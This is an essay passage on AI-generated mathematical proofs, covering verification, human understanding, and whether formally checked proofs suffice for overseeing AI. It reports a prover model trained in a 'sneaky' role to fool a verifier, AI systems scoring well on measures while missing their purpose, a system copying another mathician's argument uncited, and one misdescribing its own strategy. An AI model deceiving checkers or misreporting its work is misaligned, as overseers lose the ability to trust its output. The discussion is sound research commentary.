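The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting Appel and Haken's proof meant changing the concept of proof. He held that mathematicians had always expected proofs to be surveyable, meaning that a person can read through them and follow them as a whole. The four-colour proof is not surveyable, because a crucial lemma depends on a computer's check of the configurations. Anyone who relies on that check must believe that the program was correct and that the machine ran it properly, and the evidence for both comes from experience. Mathematicians therefore had to either deny that the theorem had a proof or admit that they knew it partly by experiment, and Tymoczko thought they should admit it.

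Tymoczko compared the computer with Simon, an imaginary Martian genius whose results were so reliable that other Martians began to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that surveyability isn't part of what a proof is. On this view, a new way of checking proofs would leave the concept of proof unchanged. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in the same year that ordinary proofs also contain calculations, and that anyone who trusts such a proof has to assume that whoever did the calculations was competent and careful. If such assumptions make a proof empirical, mathematics was partly empirical long before 1976.

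In his 1998 reply, Tyler Burge started from the same observation but reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that people can know a theorem a priori, meaning that their justification does not depend on experience, even if they learned it from a computer. A mathematician on page 40 of a long proof relies on remembering what page 3 established, but does not use "my memory is usually reliable" as an extra premise. Memory helps the mathematician follow the proof but is not part of the justification. Burge said the same of reading and hearing. He held that people are entitled to accept what a rational source appears to tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. He argued that this entitlement can extend to computers, because their intelligible output depends on the reasoning of the people behind them.

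Burge's account works well for a pocket calculator, which people trust without investigating. It is less helpful when people have a reason for doubt, as they do with AI provers, which often produce convincing but faulty arguments. They then need positive evidence that the proof is correct, which for very long proofs includes compiler logs and agreement between separate programs. Tymoczko's description is closer to what mathematicians do, although Burge could say that these checks only remove the doubt and restore the original entitlement.

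A person might know the theorem a priori, on Burge's account, or by experiment, on Tymoczko's, and still have no idea why it is true. Tymoczko's idea of surveying a proof combines checking it with grasping it as a whole, but a proof assistant does only the checking.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Gamburd places computer proofs on a staircase, according to how much of each proof a human has followed. He points out that people devised the strategies for proving the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture and could explain them to each other. He thinks OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, released on 8 September 2026, belongs a step higher.

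The prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, and the proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches until its speed becomes infinite. NPR reports that some 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens. The result was a 166-page paper and 616,000 lines of Lean. As the last section explained, the two do not always contain the same argument. Gamburd wrote soon afterwards that nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole paper.

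Mathematicians who looked at it said they had learned little. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told NPR that extracting any human understanding from it had been very difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how one idea leads to another. He thought it could advance the field after some serious rewriting, but said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". Both accepted that it was probably correct, and Gómez-Serrano said there was a consensus about this because the Lean code compiled.

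Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called the paper terribly written. He and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same problem, and Buckmaster was in a public dispute with OpenAI about how it had treated them, so his judgment is not impartial. Maynard had also signed a statement criticising AI companies. But Gómez-Serrano's complaints about the missing plan are specific, and other readers can check them. Hamami and Morris say that to understand a proof, a reader must reconstruct its plan.

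Buckmaster and Alpöge also relied heavily on AI, and Buckmaster admits that their paper was rushed and not very well written. But he says its introduction contains all the key ideas, and Tao reports that Buckmaster explained the main ones to him by phone in half an hour. So AI use alone does not explain why people found OpenAI's paper so hard to follow. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on their approach for a year and could say what mattered in it.

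OpenAI's paper therefore seems to belong to Litt's first category. At 166 pages it is long, but experts often read longer papers, and Gamburd says that people can presumably read this one too. He worries more about proofs that are "not merely unread but unreadable", which he expects AI systems to produce before long. He argues that training rewards these systems for correct proofs, as judged by a proof checker, but not for readable ones. That is only a reason to expect badly written proofs, though, and people may well be able to follow those if someone rewrites them.

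### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ...

and which mathematicians extend to every complex number except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis states that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which limits how irregular the primes can be. For example, a standard estimate called the logarithmic integral predicts 78,628 primes below a million, and there are 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million.

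#### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean library, but no paper setting out the proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) puts the library at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

People, not Claude, wrote the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and they did so before anyone had a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how they added it to Mathlib along with the zeta function. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. It has to exclude 1 because functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary value at 1, where the zeta function is undefined. The same project used these definitions to prove a classical theorem about primes, which would probably have failed if the definitions were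 badly wrong.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, recorded his checks on a public page. According to HeadTopics, he compiled every file without errors and confirmed that the library proves Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. He found that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the hypothesis itself as an assumption. He then ran checkers written independently of Lean's kernel. Nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche in just over three. Lean4lean accepted all the files after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps that had stopped it on five of them. He also checked whether the theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

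ENTER.CO also reports that someone rebuilt the project on an isolated computer and got an identical proof file, more than 61 billion bytes long. According to the same report, nanoda and con-leche come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem. Any such proof must assume that Lean's axioms are consistent.

The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib announced on 21 November that they had "full confidence" in the proof. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, they too had checked both the formal statement and the logic, and had used independent checkers. This is better certification than almost any human proof has had. Litt thought the proof exceedingly likely to be correct, but said no human understood it yet.

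#### What Alpöge understood

Alpöge himself understood part of the argument. He writes in his note, excerpted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he had combined two ideas in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem, but that Claude then far outpaced him. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admitted to a limited grasp of some of the mathematics in the proof, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms, highly symmetric functions used in number theory.

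According to the note, the argument descends from Sergei Stepanov's proof of an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis that limits how many solutions an equation can have in a finite number system. For an equation with N solutions, Stepanov's method is to find a polynomial of degree D, not identically zero, that has each solution as a root m times over. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repeats, so mN ≤ D and N ≤ D/m. The limit on N is therefore stricter when D is small and m is large.

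Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of repeated roots, so Alpöge and Claude's proof uses divisibility instead. A nonzero whole number divisible by 2¹⁰ must be at least 1,024 in size, so it cannot be both highly divisible and small. The proof uses a chain of operations called theta lifts to build objects to which a similar conflict applies. Each lift turns one highly symmetric function into another and adds some divisibility. According to the note, Alpöge was amazed by Claude's suggestion that the chain should have about √X links for a weighted count of the primes up to X.

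A toy calculation with an invented inequality shows why this length is natural. Let R be the error in the count, and suppose that a chain of m links gives mR ≤ X + m². Then R ≤ X/m + m. The first term is large when the chain is short and the second is large when it is long. Their sum is smallest at m = √X, which gives R ≤ 2√X, about the size of error that the Riemann hypothesis allows. The inequality in the proof is far more complicated, but it also balances a gain proportional to m against a loss proportional to m².

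Following this outline is far from understanding the proof. Alpöge says it contains tens of such surprises. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, reacting to an AI-led analysis of the code, wrote that it contains basically all the number theory of the last fifty years. Very few people know all the fields involved, so specialists may each have to understand a different part, as with the classification of finite simple groups.

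#### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge had described the written proof as more than 250,000 pages long, but on 23 November he said this was a joke. He had not wanted to attach a careless AI-written account to such a problem and did not think he could produce a readable one, so he made the Lean version long on purpose. Business Standard quotes him as saying it "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". In his note he had already predicted that mathematicians would massively simplify the argument, probably at once.

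Two days after Luke Sernau explained the joke, he and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions made with Claude. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the compact one has about 76,000 lines, not counting comments and blank lines, and that the other, meant to be easier to read, has about 300,000. Both prove the same main theorems as the original. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, announced on 26 November that several programs had checked the compact version and found no errors, and Sutherland's checks also succeeded. The reduction is therefore as well confirmed as a formal proof can be within a few days. Certification also made shortening the proof much safer, because a kernel would reject any cut that broke it.

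Rubinstein was also writing an account of the ideas, with help from three AI systems. His 265-page draft of 22 November is incomplete because several intermediate results still lack a proof that people can readily follow. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a shorter analysis in which he sets out the basic argument in fifteen steps. It also reports two full-length reconstructions in ordinary mathematical language, one of 1,687 pages and one of 1,155 pages by Bartosz Naskręcki. AI systems did much of the work on both reconstructions, and nobody has independently reviewed either in full. They could therefore differ from the formal proof in ways nobody has noticed yet, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper did.

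In early December 2026, several independent programs had certified the theorem, nobody had documented a serious error, and no person was known to understand the whole proof. The AI company Axiom Math had announced an extension to a wider family of zeta functions, but its Lean code assumes three results from the literature as extra axioms, and people still had to confirm that these match the published theorems. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not awarded its prize, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Alessandro Maria Masullo had also written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, although he said it was far from ready. Mathematicians had long expected the hypothesis to be true. Understanding AI reports that they hope to get new ideas for other problems from Alpöge's proof, but that the code was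 too long and too rough for anyone to say whether it contains any.

### Length as evidence

The reduction matters because people had used the size of the original to argue that nobody could ever understand it. The table shows how long it would take to read several formal proofs at one line a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

| Formal proof | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, original | 17,374,215 | 145 years |
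| Navier–Stokes | 616,000 | 5 years |
| Riemann hypothesis, readable version | 300,000 | 2½ years |
| Riemann hypothesis, compact version | 76,000 | 8 months |
| Four-colour theorem | 60,000 | 6 months |

At one minute a line, the original would take more than a human lifetime to go through, while a proof of the same theorems, published five days later, would take less than a year. The rate is arbitrary, and lines in a compact proof probably take longer than most. Someone judging by length alone would have placed the original in Litt's second category without good reason, because much of that length was material the proof did not need, as Alpöge had admitted.

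The change is less impressive as a simplification of the mathematics, because removing unnecessary code can shorten a formal proof by 99.6 per cent and leave every difficult idea in place. The shortest proof is also not necessarily the easiest to understand. The version that Sernau and his colleagues intended for readers is about four times as long as the compact one. Extra detail helps a reader when it reveals the plan of the proof, but it can otherwise be a hindrance, as the two-column proof in the study of explanatory value showed.

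The four-colour theorem shows that a short formal proof can hide a large amount of computation. Gonthier's 60,000 lines look manageable, but part of the proof is a program that Coq runs to check all the configurations. A person could study the program and understand why its answer is reliable without ever seeing most of the cases. The compact proof of the Riemann hypothesis is slightly longer, but it may contain far more that is worth understanding.

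Even before computers, first proofs were often much longer than necessary. In 1905 Emanuel Lasker took 98 pages to prove a theorem in algebra that modern authors prove in less than a page.

Some theorems have no short proof in a given system, as Kurt Gödel showed. Take a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, assume that everything they prove is true, and consider the sentence "This sentence has no proof from these axioms in fewer than a googolplex of symbols". (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) If the sentence had a proof that short, it would be false, but the axioms prove nothing false. So it has no such proof, and is therefore true. One can prove it from the axioms by checking every shorter string of symbols and confirming that none is a proof of it, but any proof from the axioms must have at least a googolplex of symbols. No physical computer could store such a proof. The argument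 above takes only a few lines because it relies on an assumption from outside the system, that the axioms are sound.

If capable specialists had worked on a proof for years with good tools, tried several times to simplify it, and still could not explain it, that would be better evidence that it is beyond human understanding. At the beginning of December, mathematicians had had Alpöge's proof for only eleven days.

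## How a verified proof becomes shared understanding

In July 2026, four months before Alpöge's announcement, Terence Tao gave a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians about what mathematicians should do if AI systems could prove research-level theorems. In August he turned it into an essay, *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026). He asks readers to suppose, whether or not they like the idea, that AI systems will become this capable, and then tries to work out what mathematicians want from solving problems.

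### From a solution to a textbook

Tao begins with the obvious goal of solving as many open problems as possible, and revises it whenever he finds a way to meet it that nobody would want. One such way is to produce wrong solutions, so he adds that somebody must verify them. Mathematicians with public email addresses already receive a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. But a proof can be verified without anyone understanding it, including the person who prompted the AI system. Tao's example is a website that tracks problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. By August it had dozens of AI-generated proofs, and for a substantial number of them no expert had volunteered to check the argument and vouch for it. Some of the submitters had said they were not qualified to do so.

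Tao therefore adds that authors must communicate the proof clearly. A clear proof does nothing for a field if nobody takes it up, so other mathematicians must also digest and accept it. In the fifth and last stage, which Tao calls canonicalization, they work the key results into the subject's textbooks and reference works.

AI tools already speed up generating and verifying proofs, and Tao expects this to continue. Communication is harder to automate because no kernel can accept or reject an explanation, though he expects AI systems to get considerably better at it. For digestion and acceptance, he thinks tools can help only in minor ways. A journal could use AI to flag submissions with missing citations or incoherent exposition, much as journals now use software to detect plagiarism, but he does not believe journals can do without human referees. A result becomes accepted when other mathematicians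 decide to use and rely on it, and authors and their tools cannot do that for them.

Canonicalization is the slowest stage and, in Tao's view, the most valuable. People restate the result in its natural generality, replace the first proof with a better one, and connect it to neighbouring results. For the keypad, the canonical theorem would probably be about evenly spaced digits in any base, with the calculator case as an exercise. Tao thinks this stage is the hardest to automate because it needs broad and deliberate agreement. He also points out that AI systems learned their mathematics from the results of this process.

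The need for agreement is a good reason to think people must make the final choice, but a weaker reason to think they must do all the work. An AI system could draft the general statement, offer several proofs and suggest connections for people to choose from. Anthropic's staff used Claude to cut the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to 76,000 lines within days, which is at least a start on replacing a first proof with a better one. Klowden and Tao also suggest that formal libraries such as Mathlib could be successors to Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who tried to set out all of mathematics in one standard form. AI systems that write for such a library already contribute to a standard form, although people still decide what to admit.

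If the early stages speed up and the later ones do not, proofs will pile up between them. Tao calls this "proof indigestion". Mathematicians designed journals, prizes and hiring rules for a time when proofs were scarce, and Tao expects them to work badly when proofs are abundant.

### Goodhart's law

Tao uses Goodhart's law, which began as the economist Charles Goodhart's observation about monetary policy, to explain how mathematics got into this position. He quotes Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In mathematics, the measure was solving problems. Mathematicians also wanted new theories, a better understanding of the world, a healthy community, well-trained students and work of lasting beauty, but they seldom had to say so because solving problems tended to produce these too. Somebody who solved a hard problem often invented a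 technique, and then a community of researchers formed around it, students learned it and textbooks explained it. Universities could therefore reward people for solving problems and get the other benefits as well.

These benefits have come with solutions mainly because people could rarely solve a hard problem without understanding it better, and an AI system may make that possible. Tao gives two further reasons to expect AI to separate solutions from understanding. Generative models are built to produce outputs that look satisfactory, so they are unusually good at scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is supposed to measure. AI companies also profit from achievements that they can quote. The point about appearances applies less to formal proofs, since how convincing a proof looks does not affect whether a kernel accepts it. But a system trained against a kernel can still do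 badly on anything the kernel does not check, including whether anybody can follow the argument.

Tao says the goals of mathematics used to advance together, but he offers no measurements to show this, and they did not always do so. For example, Thurston proved theorems about foliations so quickly that people left the field. This case still supports Tao's explanation of what goes wrong, because the proofs came faster than other people could absorb them.

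By October Tao was blunter. According to The Indian Express, he said in a lecture at Caltech that blindly optimising problem-solving alone was now harming the long-term health of mathematics. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a coast but are not the reason for the voyage. If a machine reaches the lighthouse at once, nobody learns what failed attempts would have taught them. This is Rav's worry about his all-knowing computer, and Brun's sieve is a good example of what might be lost. People would not necessarily stop exploring, though. They might choose problems that are difficult for machines, or care more about questions without a yes-or-no answer.

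In September, three days after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medal winners had made a similar complaint in a statement criticising what they called "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. NPR names James Maynard and Martin Hairer among the signatories. Maynard said the problem had never been only about getting an answer, because people wanted the understanding behind it. He also thought the episode could have shown how well people and AI can work together.

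The events leading up to the statement fit Goodhart's law quite well. OpenAI says it began its effort after hearing rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. NPR estimates that the computing for the Navier–Stokes solution cost 6 to 10 million dollars. Buckmaster blames OpenAI's haste for the rushed state of his own paper with Alpöge. If he is right, the race to be first made the paper's exposition worse.

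### Odorless proofs and polished ones

Klowden and Tao described in March 2026 what a proof might lack if a system learns only to satisfy a checker. A human proof usually comes with information that is not part of the deduction, such as why the author tried this approach, which steps matter most and whether the argument extends to other cases. Good writers supply much of this without being asked, but an AI system trained only for formal correctness is not rewarded for doing so. Klowden and Tao expect it to produce "odorless" proofs, which resemble well-written human proofs and may pass every formal check, but give much less insight than a reader would expect. The name extends their idea that experienced mathematicians can smell a bad proof. An odorless proof does not smell wrong, but it also lacks the usual hints about where to look.

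AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean. The proofs were correct but contained many redundant or inexplicable steps.

The August essay also raises the worry that a proof can be too slickly written. When people struggle with a step, they tend to show it in their writing by apologising, changing notation or stating an unusually careful lemma. Tao calls these traces natural friction and thinks they help readers see where to slow down. He distinguishes them from artificial friction, such as typos and bad organisation, which helps nobody. A model that polishes a text may remove both kinds, making difficult steps look as easy as routine ones.

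A reader of the proof that √2 is irrational could miss that it depends on the step from "a² is even" to "a is even", which is the step that fails if 4 replaces 2. Writing a as 2c is just notation. A text that puts both steps in one smooth sentence is correct, but it does not help a reader guess which step to test.

As evidence that friction is valuable, Tao offers a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He learned how Bourgain thought by working through such papers, and eventually he looked forward to reading them. But most readers are less able than Tao, and some presumably gave up. Thurston blamed the cryptic remarks in his own papers on foliations for driving people away. Authors could provide the benefit of friction without making readers struggle by saying which step was hard and what they tried before it worked.

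### What expert referees found

The best evidence on how AI systems write up research mathematics comes from First Proof, a project that tests them on problems whose solutions nobody has published. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten problems from mathematicians who had already solved them in at most eight pages. They ran four AI systems on the problems without human help, for up to 24 hours each. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses built by academic teams, which are programs that call existing models many times and check their work. Thirty experts refereed the 39 resulting solutions without knowing which system had written which. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

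Those verdicts reveal little about exposition, because the organisers told referees to give any correct and comprehensible solution at least "minor revisions", however badly written it was. The referees' comments on exposition, which the organisers also requested, are more useful. Referees repeatedly found that the systems treated routine parts in meticulous detail and hurried over the hardest steps. Sometimes the systems claimed that a key point followed from "standard arguments", or cited a paper that did not contain the result. This problem is worse than the one Tao raises about polish, because the text slows the reader down in the wrong places.

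Two solutions to a problem in computability theory, the study of what algorithms can do, show how much presentation can vary when the mathematics is similar. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote one for $13, and the referees thought its exposition perhaps slightly better than a typical human's. A harness built on the same model produced a similar argument for $189, but it proved things that no mathematician would bother to prove and was at times so pedantic that referees lost the train of thought. A third solution was correct in its technical details, but one referee called its description of its own strategy "at best misleading". A kernel would not detect that flaw, but anyone trying to reconstruct the plan would start from the wrong one.

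Three of the systems solved a geometry problem by adapting Richard Schwartz's recent proof about how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band, a loop with a half-twist. One copied parts of his argument almost line by line, including his labels, without citing him. This was unfair to Schwartz and unhelpful to readers, who could have turned to his paper for the ideas. None of the solutions had diagrams, which the referees considered necessary for following such constructions.

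Another problem shows how a correct solution can miss an important connection. Take non-negative weights that add up to 1, and switch each one on independently with probability p. The problem is to find the values of p for which, for every choice of weights, the total of the switched-on weights is at least p with probability at least p. This fails for p = 0.4 with three weights of 1/3, because at least two must be on, and the chance of this is 3(0.4)² − 2(0.4)³ = 0.352. One system found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved the claim for certain fractions, including a family that appeared to be new. It received a pass based on the referees' reports.

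The system's proof was correct as far as it went, but it relied on a special case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture without identifying it as one. The conjecture says that if n numbers have a non-negative sum and n is at least 4k, then the number of groups of k of them with a non-negative sum is at least the number of ways to choose k − 1 things from n − 1. For example, if eight numbers have a non-negative sum, then at least seven pairs of them do too. If the numbers are one 7 and seven copies of −1, exactly seven pairs do, because each must include the 7. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, made the connection to the conjecture and regarded it as the main novelty of their own solution. It let them use a theorem of Alexey Pokrovskiy that settles the question for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

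In October 2026 the organisers ran a third batch and scored correctness, exposition and citation separately. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, a harness called ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, yet about a third of its responses received negative average scores for exposition. A system can therefore solve nearly all the problems and still explain some of its solutions poorly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. Four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven for ProofCouncil, which uses the same model. So additional checking can improve citations, but ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run and Astra $36. The two batches cannot be used to judge whether exposition is improving, because the problems were new and the scoring had changed.

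### The manuscripts of October 2026

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, far more than a panel like First Proof's could referee. Sources count their contents differently. Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* reports more than 350 findings. OpenAI groups the manuscripts into 372 families, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) treats as 372 problems, of which OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent. The Indian Express reports that 300 of the 719 results left after the three withdrawals, or 42 per cent, have a Lean formalisation. Leech and colleagues also give 42 per cent, but as a share of the problems. They add that by 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original questions.

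Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said that one of the results, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal. In a post quoted by thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI*, he explained that the Riemann hypothesis implies there are none with real part above 1/2, but that until then mathematicians had excluded only a region that gets thinner as the imaginary part grows. He could see that the statement was important without having digested the proof. Six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude's proof of the full hypothesis made the statement redundant. If mathematicians can still learn something from the October proof, it must be from its methods, and somebody has to read the proof to find out.

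People who tried to read the manuscripts were less enthusiastic. The blog post *Slopocalypse* describes scrolling through long lists of papers, trying to read a couple, and discovering that the lists covered only a fraction of the total. Its author asks why OpenAI did not use its own model to organise the papers, or attempt far fewer problems and work on making the papers readable. He suspects the company was exploiting a weakness in how mathematicians give credit, since they reward solved problems as a proxy for new understanding. This is Tao's Goodhart argument, made much more angrily. Vaishnavi Sundararajan objected to leaving researchers with the unpaid work of checking proofs that may not have been written for people.

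If two referees each spent a week on every manuscript, the work would take 1,444 weeks, or about 28 years of one person's time. First Proof brought together 30 experts for 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each.

These reactions come from people who wrote publicly in the first few days, so they are much weaker evidence than First Proof's reports. Tao says that authors help others absorb a result by describing their insights and false starts. But according to Leech and colleagues, only ten of the proofs in the release came with the prompts OpenAI used and a compressed summary of what the model had tried. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes OpenAI's promise to improve the citations and exposition in future releases.

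### Training models to be easier to check

Researchers had already tried to train models to write more legibly. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI set up a game between two language models, using school arithmetic problems. A small model, the verifier, stood in for a person checking the work of a more capable system, and learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, was rewarded for solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct. In its "helpful" role, those solutions had to be correct, and in its "sneaky" role, they had to be wrong. The researchers retrained the verifier after each round so that it got better at catching the wrong solutions.

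The researchers also asked people to judge solutions under a time limit. People made nearly twice as many mistakes judging solutions from a model trained heavily for correct answers alone as they did with a less heavily trained model. As training in the game went on, they instead became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The more legible helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers, a loss researchers call a legibility tax.

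In formal mathematics, a kernel now does the verifier's intended job better than the verifier. It is a far simpler program than the systems whose proofs it checks, and unless it has a bug, no sneaky prover can get an invalid proof past it. Formal proofs are therefore about as easy to check as a proof can be, yet people find most of them unreadable. In the keypad example, the sixteen divisions are easier to check than the algebra but explain less. Training a model to write proofs that are easy to check may even encourage the pedantry that referees disliked, since splitting an argument into tiny steps makes each step easier to accept.

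Kirchner's results are still relevant to informal proofs, which no kernel checks. Training for understanding would need a different reward. A weaker model could read the proof and then be asked to do something new, such as prove a variation or find the step that fails when a hypothesis changes. Such tasks show whether a student has understood a proof. First Proof's exposition scores are another possible target, although training usually takes far more judgments than 30 referees can provide. Goodhart's law would apply to both, since a prover might learn to include hints for the likely questions or to write in a style that referees enjoy.

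### Whether AI systems can do the explaining

Adam Brown, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that a proof may not bring understanding, but he expects AI to help with both. HeadTopics reports that he hopes AI systems will become better than people at finding, interpreting and explaining proofs. He describes language models patiently explaining things that he, an expert, did not know. If they could do the same for new mathematics, he says, they could break a complicated proof into parts that people can follow. De Moura also thinks researchers could understand a machine's proof by studying it one part at a time.

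The condition about new mathematics is important because a model explaining an established theory can draw on textbooks and lectures by people who spent decades finding good ways to present it. Nobody has done that work for a proof that appeared last week. On Tao's account, a model that explained such a proof well would have to do part of the canonicalization itself. The AI-assisted explanations of the Riemann hypothesis proof are an early and largely unreviewed attempt to do this.

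Even an excellent explanation might not be enough, because readers may have to do some of the work themselves. Tao's struggle with Bourgain's papers suggests this, as do the studies in which students learned more after training in explaining each line to themselves, and less from a recorded commentary. But explanations and the reader's own work can go together. A commentary is the same for everyone, while a reader can question a language model about the step that puzzles them, much as specialists question each other in the conversations that Thurston described. A model could also withhold the explanation until the reader has tried. The danger is that people will ask for the answer instead. Klowden and Tao say that many students already do this with their coursework and fail to develop the skills it was meant to teach.

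Kontorovich says he does mathematics to understand, and that if an AI system gave him an enormous proof, he would ask how it had done it. He also distinguishes using a proof to check one's understanding from understanding itself. A person could apply the same caution to an AI system's explanation. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rebuilding a formal proof, rerunning the process that produced it, and independently reconstructing its argument. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can rebuild the proof. A reader who can reconstruct the argument without going back to the chat has learned something from it.

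Tao proposes a similar test for authors. He thinks they should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct attributions. He would regard even a formally verified proof as incomplete if no human could properly explain it.

Tao's rule has merit for journals because it makes the people who want credit for a proof do the work of digesting it. It is harder to accept as a description of what a proof is, because if no step is missing, the theorem follows from the axioms whether or not anyone can give the talk, and mathematicians will use it. The rule also leaves open how much each author must be able to explain. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that some papers have 20 authors who each understand one part, with nobody understanding the whole, and he thinks that is fine. A team like that could share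 the talk. Alpöge had only Claude to share it with, and he had admitted that he did not fully grasp some of the mathematics, so by Tao's rule the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was probably still incomplete in early December 2026.

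## Whether checked but not understood proofs are enough for human oversight

People wrote the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before there was a proof, several independent programs accepted the proof, and as far as anyone knows, nobody understands all of it. A mathematician may find this unsatisfying. Someone who only has to decide whether to rely on the theorem has less to complain about, and the same may be true of people who oversee AI systems that prove more than they can follow. The argument that checked proofs are enough for them goes like this:

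1. The purpose of oversight is to avoid relying on wrong outputs.
2. A sound checker rejects every invalid proof, however clever or ill-disposed the prover.
3. People understand the formal statement.

Conclusion: people do not need to understand the proof.

This argument does not require anyone to trust the prover, so it appeals to people who worry about AI systems much more capable than their overseers.

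### Provably safe systems and guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) apply the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across intellectual work. They want dangerous machines to run only "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would not make anything without a proof that the product was safe. They divide the work into finding an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker, and people keep control of the specification. The checker can be very small, and one for the proof language MetaMath has 300 lines.

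Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement has a proof from given axioms if it holds in every model of them. Since computers have finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated in some way that a hostile AGI might find. This is right in principle, but a proof can exist and be far too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that the system is unsafe. The theorem also applies only to a mathematical description of the machine, and someone has to make sure that the description fits the machine.

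Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the requirements in more detail. (Tegmark and Omohundro are among the seventeen authors.) A guaranteed safe system needs three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings and covers every future effect relevant to safety;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, ideally after public deliberation;
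- a verifier, which provides a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing how far the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers from 0 to 10. Level 9 includes formal proofs, and level 10 also requires that people can read and check the proof themselves. The paper says that level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because people need to understand only the few hundred lines of the checker. But it also calls for an understandable world model, and one of its higher grades for world models requires human experts to audit the whole model. So the proposal still requires people to understand a great deal about the model and the specification, though not the proof.

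Even a perfect proof of safety is only as reliable as the world model it uses. If the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent if ε is 0.001 and 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million.

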